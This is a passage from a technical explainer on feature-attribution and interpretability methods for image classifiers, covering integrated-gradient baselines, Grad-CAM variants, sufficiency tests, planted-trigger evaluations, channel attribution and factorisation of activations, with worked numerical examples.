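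Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet network, as a photograph faded in from its baseline. The output for the correct class rose quickly in the faintest versions and then barely changed. The attributions collected over any stretch of this path add up to the change in output over that stretch, so attributions from the long flat part sum to almost zero. Individual pixels can still receive sizeable positive and negative values there, which look like evidence in the map. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) addresses this by computing attributions at the part of the path where the model makes its decision.

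### Pixels that match the baseline

The factor x_i − x′_i in the formula for integrated gradients can also leave important regions unmarked. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0 however steep the gradients are. Sturmfels and colleagues show a map for "killer whale" that leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. With a baseline of any other single colour, pixels of that colour get 0 instead. Pixels close to the baseline colour also get little attribution. With a black baseline and a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 10 gets only about 4% of the attribution of a white pixel with the same average gradient.

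This behaviour is partly intended, because the baseline stands for the absence of information and a method shouldn't give credit to something absent. But a killer whale's black colouring is also information. Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a medical model that uses blood sugar as an input. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be in mortal danger, but a baseline of 0 would give that measurement no importance.

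Their article compares several replacements, each with its own weakness:

| Baseline | Construction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest image | Move every colour value to the more distant end of its range | Contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred copy | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Gives little to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Random noise | Draw every value at random | Some pixels match the original by chance |
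| Many baselines | Average the attributions over noise or training images | Needs more computation, and someone has to choose the distribution |

The blurred copy probably wouldn't rescue the whole whale, because the middle of a large black area looks much the same after blurring.

Averaging over many baselines can also move the blind spot to a different pixel value. In a linear model, where the gradient w_i is the same everywhere, the average attribution is w_i times the difference between the pixel and the average baseline. With uniform noise, that average is mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets 0. In a real network, gradients differ between paths, so the terms may not cancel exactly. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), averaging over training images often causes the opposite mistake, exaggerating the importance of irrelevant background.

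Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the article doesn't name a best one. The network wasn't trained on photographs with pixels removed, so its score may drop because the pictures differ from its training data, not because the missing pixels mattered.

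### Several regions that would each be enough

Redundancy between whole regions is common enough to measure. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 49 patches and looked for small sets of patches that were sufficient. A set counted as sufficient if a VGG network that saw only those patches kept at least 90% of its original confidence, and if no smaller set within it met that threshold. Searching all possible sets was impossible, so they used a saliency map to guide which patches to add and kept the 15 most promising sets at each step.

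About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the picture. When they selected patches with Grad-CAM or with I-GOS, another saliency method, only about 50% did. The search then counted how many separate sufficient regions each photograph had:

| Sufficient regions found | No patches in common | At most one patch in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
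| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

At least 18% of photographs had two or more non-overlapping regions that would each have been enough alone. The true share may be higher, since a narrower search that kept only 3 sets found 13%, and a wider one might find more. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 separate regions per photograph and says the most common number was two, which can't be true if 79% of photographs had only one. If those figures are right and the shares are wrong, redundancy is more common than the table shows.

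A second sufficient region doesn't have to be missing from the saliency map. In one example, a photograph of a goldfinch, Shitole and colleagues found three regions that each led to a confident answer, although two saliency maps gave a much narrower impression. Another map might mark all three. It still couldn't show that any one of them was enough, as these scores for two regions at (1, 1) illustrate:

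| Score | Full image | One region removed | Both removed | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Either region is enough for the first score, and the third needs both. All three produce the same map.

Shitole and colleagues propose the structured attention graph, a display that keeps this information. It starts with up to three sufficient regions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows what remains after deleting one patch, along with the network's confidence in the class. It continues deleting patches until the confidence falls below 40%. In one case, the network misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83% with a fence and its reflection both visible, and 52% with the fence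 alone. The reflection alone wasn't enough.

All of these numbers depend on how patches are hidden. The main experiments set hidden pixels to zero. When Shitole and colleagues blurred them instead, small regions were sufficient for more photographs. They suspect that the hard edges of blacked-out patches had disturbed the network, so some regions may have appeared insufficient only because of those edges.

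### Repeated objects

A Grad-CAM map can mark one of two dogs in a photograph and leave the other almost unmarked. Grad-CAM uses one weight per channel for the whole image, so it marks both dogs equally if they activate the same channels equally strongly. The marking can be uneven when the dogs differ in size or pose and activate different channels. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay et al., 2017) explains this with an example where each channel is either on or off at each location, with a gradient of 1 where it is on and 0 elsewhere.

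Suppose one channel on a 14-by-14 grid responds to a large dog at 40 positions and another responds to a small dog at 4, with a gradient of 1 at each of those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 196 positions, so the weights are 40/196 and 4/196, or about 0.20 and 0.02. The small dog appears ten times fainter, even though each position on it affects the score just as much. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. In this example, it divides each channel's gradients by their total, so both channels get a weight of 1 and both dogs appear equally bright.

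For real networks the weights are more complicated. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023), which uses Grad-CAM++ outside ordinary photography, gives the general formula:

α_k = Σ_p c_pk · max(0, ∂y/∂a_pk)

c_pk = (∂²y/∂a_pk²) / (2 ∂²y/∂a_pk² + Σ_q a_qk · ∂³y/∂a_pk³)

Here y is the class score, and the factor c_pk decides how much position p counts. If y is the exponential of a logit that depends linearly on the activations, the fraction simplifies to

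c_pk = 1 / (2 + g_pk · Σ_q a_qk)

where g_pk is the gradient of the logit. The correction therefore depends on how large the gradients are. With activations and gradients of 1, the large dog is only 1.4 times as bright as the small one. With gradients of 0.01 it is 8.5 times as bright, which is hardly better than Grad-CAM's factor of ten. For gradients this small, c_pk is close to 1/2 everywhere, and all that remains is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients dropped.

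*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) makes the stronger claim in its title. It also notes that some software uses the name Grad-CAM for this positive-gradient version, so two maps labelled Grad-CAM may come from different formulas.

This fading isn't a problem in every network. At the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet or a ResNet, a channel's gradient is the same at every position, so an object's size doesn't affect the channel's weight. Grad-CAM++ mainly helps with networks such as VGG-16 and with earlier layers.

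### Coarse grids

A class activation map for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels often starts as a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 numbers. Each cell of the coarser grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. A dog's eye measuring 12 by 12 pixels would fill about 14% of a cell, so one number covers both the eye and the fur around it. If the network used the eye but not the fur, enlarging the map could not show this.

Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The result looks smooth and detailed, but its 50,176 pixels are all calculated from only 49 numbers. If three cells in a row have values of 10, 5 and 0, the brightness falls in a straight line from the first to the last, so any separate evidence in the middle cell looks like the edge of the bright spot next to it.

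LayerCAM can use the finer grids of earlier layers, but methods with one weight per channel gain less from them. Early channels respond to simple features such as edges, which occur all over a photograph, and a single weight brightens all of them.

### Scaling and thresholds

A region can have a correct, positive attribution and still be nearly invisible. Most heatmaps are scaled so that the highest value becomes the brightest colour. If one pixel has a value of 100 and fifty others have 5 each, the fifty contribute 250 in total, but each appears at 5% of full brightness, which is nearly black.

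Sturmfels and colleagues limit this effect by capping attributions at the 99th percentile. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the brightest 500 or so then share one colour, and the rest get brighter. Readers can no longer see differences among the strongest pixels. The same happens when software caps attributions at a fixed value. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) warn that their own example maps can mislead for this reason.

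Thresholds hide weak evidence completely. A rule that keeps pixels above half the maximum removes all fifty pixels in the example. A rule that keeps the brightest 5% marks 2,509 pixels in every photograph, whether the network relied on a tiny detail or the whole scene. Printing the scale beside each map and using the same scale for all maps in a comparison would at least let readers see how strong the marked evidence is.

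### Tests with a known answer

To tell whether a saliency map has missed something, researchers need to know what the network used. They can ensure this by preventing part of an image from affecting the output or by planting a feature that changes the network's answer.

#### Disconnected grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, made 2-by-2 grids from photographs that the network had each classified with at least 99% confidence. In the first version of the test, the whole grid goes through the network, and a good map for one class should mark the photograph of that class. A map that also marks another photograph may still be right, because the other photograph may have affected the score for that class. Two breeds of dog share features, for example, and in one grid the dog in the lower right influenced the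 score for the dog in the upper left.

In the stricter version, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own final classification layers, so the other three photographs can't influence its score. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the upper left and lower right corners to test whether a method marks anything that looks like the class or only what the output depends on.

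A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that lies in the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly bright one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG19 and ResNet-152. An earlier version of their study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used the smaller VGG11 and ResNet-18. They found similar trends in both versions.

On the disconnected grids, Grad-CAM's last-layer maps marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. LayerCAM avoided this. Grad-CAM's mistake is the reverse of the fading small dog, but both come from using one weight per channel. RISE did badly because it credits pixels outside the correct photograph whenever they share a random mask with pixels inside it. The gradient methods were bound to be nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph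 is zero.

On the ordinary grids, integrated gradients and input times gradient spread their positive values almost evenly across the grid when computed at the pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at the last convolutional layer. People usually compute Grad-CAM at that layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from explaining much less of the network.

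Pixel-level maps scored better when Rao and colleagues blurred them. On VGG19, heavily blurred integrated gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on an image 448 pixels wide, so it removed most of the fine detail that makes pixel maps attractive. This loss doesn't affect the score, which depends only on which quarter of the image contains the attribution.

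For the same reason, the score can't detect an omission. If a network recognised a bird by its head and wings, a map that marked only one pixel of the beak would score 1. The blocked-strip test has the same limitation, because both tests measure how much attribution falls on regions that can't matter. A map can pass both while leaving most of the important regions unmarked.

#### Planted triggers

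Casper and colleagues instead planted features they knew mattered. They retrained a network on ImageNet photographs, a few of which had a small picture added and a false label. Afterwards, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time, and a clownfish made it choose albatross 93.3% of the time. Similarly, a green star made it classify wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it classify red wolves as geese. An engineer looking for this fault would want the saliency map to mark the planted picture.

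They tried 16 methods on 100 photographs with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph without using the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Plain gradients and four methods that hide or change parts of the input did slightly better on average, but integrated gradients, DeepLift and guided backpropagation did not.

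Occlusion may have succeeded partly because the test's trigger is one compact patch with no substitute elsewhere in the picture, which is the easiest case for a method that covers one area at a time. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion tends to struggle with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

An earlier analysis of the experiment scored maps by their average absolute distance from the mask and added a completely blank map as a competitor. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always lost to the blank map. This sounds damning, but the two scores treat omissions very differently. The triggers in training measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of a photograph. Three made-up maps for a trigger of that size, with values of 0 and 1 only, would score as follows:

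| Map | Correlation (higher is better) | Average distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | undefined | 0.082 |
| A tenth of the trigger and nothing else | 0.30 | 0.073 |
| The whole trigger and its surroundings, 49% of the photograph | 0.30 | 0.408 |

Correlation gives the second and third maps the same score, although one misses 90% of the trigger and the other misses none. Average distance gives a much better score to the map that leaves out most of the trigger. On this measure, a map with values between 0 and 1 scores better than the blank one only if more than half of its total brightness lies on the trigger. Scoring worse than the blank map therefore mostly indicates that a method put too much brightness elsewhere, and it doesn't show that the trigger went unmarked.

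The mask also only approximates the region the network relies on. The whole trigger changes the answer, but the eyes of the smiley face may be enough to change it. A map that marked only the eyes would then be correct but still lose points.

A simpler case shows why looking at a map is no substitute for such tests. Sturmfels and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector outlined the digit neatly, which most people would find convincing, but did not show that the network was using the corner. Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines taken from the training images, marked the corner. With a single black baseline, the method could not have marked the corner of any 0, because that corner is also black.

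## Channel attribution and what it leaves out

Even a saliency map that marked every region the network relied on wouldn't show what the network had detected there. Channel attribution does, because it adds up the activation cube in the other direction. It keeps the channels separate and sums over positions:

A_k = Σ_p a_pk · g_pk

As before, a_pk is the activation of channel k at position p, and g_pk is the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation. Suppose the floppy-ear detector fires at three positions with activations of 2, 3 and 1, and the gradients of the Labrador logit there are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to an attribution of 1.4 for the channel to Labrador.

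### From a list of numbers to a display

Knowing that channel 301 scored 1.4 would help few readers, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each channel with a picture of what it detects. The pictures come from feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels so that the channel fires more strongly. Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to verbal labels because some visual patterns, such as the shimmering column where sunlight hits rippling water, have no common name.

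The display then works like this:

1. Compute every channel's attribution to the class and sort the channels.
2. Show the pictures for the channels at the top of the list.
3. For a channel the reader points at, list the classes it supports most.
4. Lay that channel's activations over the photograph as a heatmap.

The article's opening figure uses these steps to ask why one class beat another. Its photograph shows a puppy and a kitten, and Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a version with the net evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Here are made-up attributions for four channels, where the last two columns subtract one class from another:

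| Channel | Labrador | Beagle | Tiger cat | Labrador − tiger cat | Labrador − beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Floppy ear | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Dog snout | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Pointed ear | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.1 |

Fur has the highest attribution to Labrador, although it supports all three classes almost equally. When Labrador is compared with tiger cat, the floppy ear is the strongest evidence for Labrador and the pointed ear is the strongest evidence for tiger cat. The floppy ear hardly matters in the comparison with beagle, which fits the announcement's description of it as raising the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

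A saliency map for Labrador shows neither the detector responsible nor the other classes that this detector supports.

### Where the detector fired

A channel's total doesn't show where in the image its contributions came from. The floppy-ear channel's total of 1.4 could come from the puppy's ear or from a folded towel next to the puppy.

The heatmap in the fourth step helps only partly, because it shows activations, not attributions. If the detector fired equally strongly on the ear and the towel, both would look equally bright, even if only the ear affected the logit. Grad-CAM has the same weakness.

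Effects in different places can also cancel. Suppose the detector has an activation of 3 on both the ear and the towel, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.4. The contributions are 1.5 and −1.2, so the total is only 0.3, and the channel may rank too low to appear in the list. A saliency map alongside the list wouldn't necessarily reveal the cancellation, as the two networks with identical totals showed. Separate totals for positive and negative contributions would reveal it, and a heatmap of a_pk · g_pk would show where each contribution arose.

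Such cancelling can happen at mixed4d, but not at the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet or a ResNet, where a channel's gradient is the same at every position.

### Attribution between hidden layers

A reader may also want to know what made the floppy-ear detector fire. The same calculation can answer this if the target is that detector's activation instead of a logit. In the 2018 display, clicking a channel shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most. The layer before mixed4d has 512 channels, which makes 270,336 pairs between the two layers, so a reader can only look at the strongest connections of one channel at a time.

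Between adjacent layers, the calculation is on firm ground. A unit in the upper layer computes

h = max(0, Σ_i w_i·a_i + b)

If the unit fires, the gradient of its output with respect to a_i is w_i, so the attribution w_i·a_i is exactly the term the network added. With b = 0, weights of 2 and −1, and activations of 2 and 1, the contributions are 4 and −1 and the unit outputs 3. But the attribution doesn't always predict the effect of removing an input. Without the first input, the sum would be −1 and the output 0, so the output would fall by 3 instead of 4.

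Over several layers, the credit can depend on the order in which activations change. Suppose the output is x₁·x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives it all to x₁. Activation times gradient, computed when both inputs are 1, gives each input a credit of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1.

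Olah and colleagues call this problem path dependence. They argue that it does not matter between adjacent layers, because the mapping there is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they say that in their experience attributing the output to high-level features gave much more consistent results than attributing it to the input, but they give no measurements. "Adjacent" is also a loose term in GoogLeNet, because each named layer is a module that can apply two convolutions in a row and sets negative values to zero after each.

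One can check an attribution by switching a channel off and running the rest of the network. This gives the exact effect of removing the channel, but takes 528 runs for one photograph at mixed4d. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a linear shortcut for similar experiments on language models. These experiments compare a clean run with a corrupted one and ask how the output of the corrupted run would change if one activation took its clean value. The shortcut estimates this as

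change = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · gradient in the corrupted run

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the network, so an analyst can use it to pick out promising channels and then switch off only those. Activation times gradient uses the same approximation, with zero as the replacement value.

### Searching for a sufficient set

Scoring channels one at a time can miss redundant channels, just as covering one region at a time can miss redundant regions. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, instead look for a small set of channels that is sufficient by itself.

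They work with mixed4d, which they call inception4d. Each channel gets a mask value m_k between 0 and 1, which multiplies its activations at every position. The masked activations then pass through the rest of GoogLeNet, and an optimiser looks for the mask that maximises

S_c(m ⊗ a) − λ·R(m)

S_c is the logit of the correct class, ⊗ multiplies each channel by its mask value, and R is a penalty that controls the size of the set. To compute R, the method sorts the mask values and takes their squared distance from a list with the desired number of ones and zeros everywhere else. For a set of two out of four channels, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) has a penalty of 0, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 1. With a large λ, the optimiser produces a mask whose values are close to 0 or 1.

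Fong and colleagues repeat the search for 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and take the smallest at which the logit is at least as high as without a mask. A photograph of a Leonberger, a large breed of dog, needed 25 channels. *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* gives the sizes for 40 more photographs:

| Channels needed | Photographs |
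|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 5 or 10 | 11 |
| 20 to 40 | 7 |
| 50 to 100 | 5 |

It is surprising that one channel out of 528 could be enough for a golden retriever or a soup bowl, but this may be partly because the mask also removes evidence against the class. Suppose one channel contributes 3, other channels contribute another 5 in favour, and the rest contribute −6. The logit is 2, and keeping only the first channel raises it to 3, even though most of the supporting evidence is gone. A single channel can also easily match the original logit if the network gave the correct class a low score. The test measures only one logit, so it doesn't show that the class would still score highest, since the other classes' logits may have risen too.

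As with image regions, there may be more than one sufficient set of channels. If either of two channels would be enough, the search keeps one and the reader doesn't learn about the other.

To picture the selected channels, Fong and colleagues use feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations align with the photograph's masked activations. They show the result next to an inversion of all 528 channels, so a reader can see which parts of the content the selected channels carry. Unlike feature visualisation, which shows what one channel responds to in general, the inversion shows what several channels encode together in one photograph. A heatmap of the masked activations, summed over channels, shows where the selected channels fired but, like the heatmap in the 2018 display, not where they affected the score.

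Averaging the masks over all validation photographs of a class ranks the channels for the whole class. Fong and colleagues show channel 466 for the chickadee, a small bird, and channel 124 for the African elephant. They describe the inversions of these channels as highly class-specific, but they judged this by eye from two examples.

### Channel contributions across 50,000 photographs

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for patterns over a whole dataset. Its method, CODEC, computes the contributions of hidden units in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and adds them up over positions. The standard calculation is integrated gradients with ten steps, which avoids some of the noise in activation times gradient. The researchers extend it to a hidden unit j by applying the chain rule along the path:

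contribution of j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j)(∂h_j/∂x_i) dα

Here h_j is the activation of the unit, y is the target, and the path runs from the baseline x′ to the photograph x as before. The calculation took about 0.29 seconds per photograph for all 16 blocks of the network, compared with 0.09 seconds for a version of activation times gradient.

#### Which output to explain

This study has the same limit as a single-class map, because each contribution must be calculated for a particular target. Keeping contributions for each of the 1,000 classes would produce 51.2 billion numbers for a layer with 1,024 channels. The researchers therefore use one target per photograph, normally the logit of the highest-scoring class. Their software also offers two other targets: the sum of the highest few logits and the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the probability is spread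 over many classes and zero when one class has all of it.

The choice of target can completely change the ranking. Treat the body and ears from the three-class dog example as two channels with activations of 1. Activation times gradient then gives:

| Target | Body | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador logit | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of the two highest logits | 10 | 0 |
| Labrador logit minus beagle logit | 0 | 2 |
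| Entropy | −0.06 | −0.43 |

Adding the top two logits doubles the shared evidence and removes the ears, which decide between the two breeds. The ears reappear in the attribution for entropy, where their negative sign shows that they make the network more certain, but not which class it becomes more certain of.

A supplementary test in the study used a contrastive target and produced contributions about as sparse as those for the top logit. Two targets can produce equally sparse contributions but have different top-ranked channels, so this result doesn't show whether the choice of target mattered.

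#### Sparsity and sign

To measure sparsity, the researchers used the Hoyer index. For n channels it is

(√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute contributions and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 1 if a single channel does everything and 0 if all contribute equally. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and became sparser towards the output. So many channels fire on a photograph without having much effect on the answer, and ranking channels by activation alone would put some of these near the top.

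The researchers also separated positive and negative contributions before summing over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones, but this link weakened towards the output. The sum therefore probably hides more in early layers, where a channel's total can be small because two large effects cancel. The researchers suggest this happens because edges and textures are strongly correlated across a photograph, so early channels need to count both for and against the class to remove these correlations. The architecture may also contribute to the weaker link near the output, since the gradient at the last layer doesn't vary with position.

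A formula in the supplement sums contributions across positions before separating the positive and negative parts, so opposite effects have already cancelled. This conflicts with the description in the main text. The later steps of the analysis use only positive contributions.

#### Removing the channels

The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each photograph's list of contributions from a few modes, which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. The modes reproduced the contributions well, with an average R² of 0.85. They were also more closely tied to individual classes than single channels were.

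The researchers then removed channels to test whether the modes mattered. For "black widow", they took the two modes most correlated with the class and removed the 2% of channels these modes weighted most heavily. Accuracy dropped sharply on black widows but stayed largely intact on other classes. A network with only the selected channels could recognise black widows and nothing else. Across the 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified such channels more reliably than modes based on activations.

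This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking picture because it tests the effect on the network's answers. But the comparison class was chosen at random, and most ImageNet classes have little in common with spiders, so channels that all spiders share would pass this test as easily as channels specific to black widows. The researchers also appear to have used the same validation photographs to find the modes and to test them.

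They repeated the analysis on a vision transformer, treating image patches as positions. Contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing channels had less specific effects than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the transformer, removing the channels from activation-based modes for a class hurt randomly chosen other classes more than the class itself. The researchers infer that some hidden units representing a class may count against it. They also caution that summing over patches may not suit how transformers organise their computation.

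### A long tail of small effects

Olah and colleagues warn that it would take hours to examine the long tail of channels that each slightly affect the output. The small sets found by Fong and colleagues and the sparse contributions in ResNet-50 suggest that a short list often contains the most influential channels. Such a list can still leave out most of the total effect.

For example, suppose 20 of the 528 channels contribute 0.2 each and the other 508 contribute 0.01 each. The top 20 add up to 4, and the other 508 add up to 5.08. The Hoyer index is still about 0.60, which looks fairly sparse. A display of the top 20 would account for 44% of the total, and the reader would see nothing about the remaining 56%. Printing the combined positive and negative contributions of the hidden channels would at least show how much is missing.

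### Channels with several meanings

Some GoogLeNet channels respond to both cats and cars. If one ranks high for a photograph of a cat on a driveway with a car behind it, the rank doesn't show which of the two it responded to. A heatmap of the channel's activations may help, because it shows where in the photograph the channel fired. Olah and colleagues also suggest generating a varied set of images that excite the channel, so that the reader sees the full range of things it responds to. They think a detector can be useful without being flawless.

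Another answer is to score a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, instead of a single channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* compares its approach with testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim and colleagues developed at the same time. Users of TCAV collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of random images. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the logit for images of a given class.

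Suppose a layer has two channels, the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradients of the zebra logit with respect to the channels are 2 and −1. The logit then rises by 0.8·2 − 0.6·1 = 1 per unit of movement towards stripes, although the second channel lowers it. A list of single channels would show the two opposite effects but not the net effect of stripes.

TCAV gives each direction a name from the start, but it can only test concepts that someone thought of and collected images for. Matrix factorisation and related methods look for combinations of channels in the activations themselves. Many researchers who study language models likewise trace computations through learned directions rather than single neurons, which they consider uninterpretable.

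### Whether the pictures show what a channel detects

Readers of channel attribution rely on pictures to tell them what each channel responds to. If the picture shows an ear but the channel responds to something else, even a correct attribution value will mislead them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They reasoned that the network should process a good "cat" visualisation much as it processes photographs of cats. They used visualisations of the output units, the only units for which it is clear what they should respond to. At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for the visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

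The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In those earlier layers, cat photographs were about as dissimilar to cat visualisations as to photographs of pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images. They would accept differences in low-level features, but expected more agreement in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

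This is only indirect evidence about the channels of mixed4d, because the tested pictures are visualisations of output units. A visualisation of a floppy-ear channel could activate the early layers in unnatural ways and still correctly show an ear, but a convincing picture is not enough to establish that it does.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a unit fires most and least says little about the rest of its behaviour. Take two units with two inputs between 0 and 1:

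f = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

f′ = 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂

Both units have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so perfect visualisations of them would be identical. At (1, 0), however, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. For neural networks in general, including trained ones, no method of predicting a unit's output from its extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations could still be a good guide to most real channels, which may behave more regularly. The paper also shows that someone who controls the network can make its visualisations display arbitrary patterns while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

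Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside real images. Olah and colleagues had already taken some of these precautions. For GoogLeNet, they examined photographs that excited a neuron to different degrees. They also made their visualisations without a model of natural images, because such a model could add content unrelated to the neuron.

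*VITAL* (2025), a later method, makes the pictures by adjusting an image until the activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those for a set of real photographs, rather than by maximising a channel's activation. To compare the distributions, it sorts both sets of values and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. Pictures made this way should do better on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, but a good result would be weak confirmation, because the method optimises something very close to what the test measures. Recording how strongly a channel fires on photographs with and without floppy ears would test the label "floppy ear" without relying on a synthetic picture.

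## Explanations that keep positions and channels together

Giving every activation its own attribution, instead of adding attributions up, would show both what the network detected and where it mattered, but mixed4d has 103,488 activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that even the 528 channels can overwhelm a user, but that any grouping loses information. It proposes fitting groups to the photograph, with each group combining positions and channels that act together.

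### Factorising the activation cube

Olah and colleagues find the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method for approximating a large table by a sum of simple ones:

1. Flatten the cube into a table A with one row per position and one column per channel. For mixed4d, this table is 196 by 528.
2. Choose the number of groups, r. Each group has a map, with one number per position, and a channel profile, with one number per channel.
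3. Multiply each group's map by its profile to get a table the size of A, and add up the r tables.
4. Adjust the maps and profiles, keeping every number at zero or above, until the sum is as close to A as possible.

With the maps as the columns of U and the profiles as the columns of W, the method minimises

‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Six groups need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many as the full cube. The usual algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the profiles held fixed and improving the profiles with the maps held fixed. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so two runs may give different groups.

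Here is a made-up cube with three positions and three channels:

| | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Edge of the dog | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Lawn | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly. The dog group has the profile (3, 1, 0) and the map (2, 1, 0), and the lawn group has the profile (0, 1, 3) and the map (0, 1, 2). The fur channel is equally active everywhere, but its activation belongs to the dog group on the head and to the lawn group on the lawn.

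The attribution of group j is the dot product of its activations with the gradient:

attribution of group j = Σ_p Σ_k u_pj · w_kj · g_pk

Suppose the gradients of the Labrador logit are 0.3 for the ear channel, 0.1 for fur and −0.1 for grass at every position. The dog group then has an attribution of 3.0 and the lawn group −0.6. Channel attribution would give fur a single total of 0.6, while the groups show that half of that total comes from activity on the lawn.

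The activations don't depend on the class, so the same groups work for all 1,000 classes. Only the gradient changes from class to class, and subtracting one class's gradient from another's gives a contrast between the two.

### Choosing what the groups should fit

In the example, the two groups add up to the layer's total attribution of 2.4. With a real photograph, a few groups can't rebuild the cube exactly, and the attribution of the remainder belongs to no group. The remainder can hold much of the attribution even when its activations are small. For example, if one channel has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, a group with only the first channel accounts for 99.75% of the squared activations but only 9% of the attribution.

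Olah and colleagues therefore recommend choosing what to factorise based on what the display is for. Groups fitted to activations show what the network detected. Groups fitted to attributions show what caused its current answer, and would keep the second channel in the example. Groups fitted to gradients show what would change the answer, and can include detectors that didn't fire. A compromise between the three is also possible.

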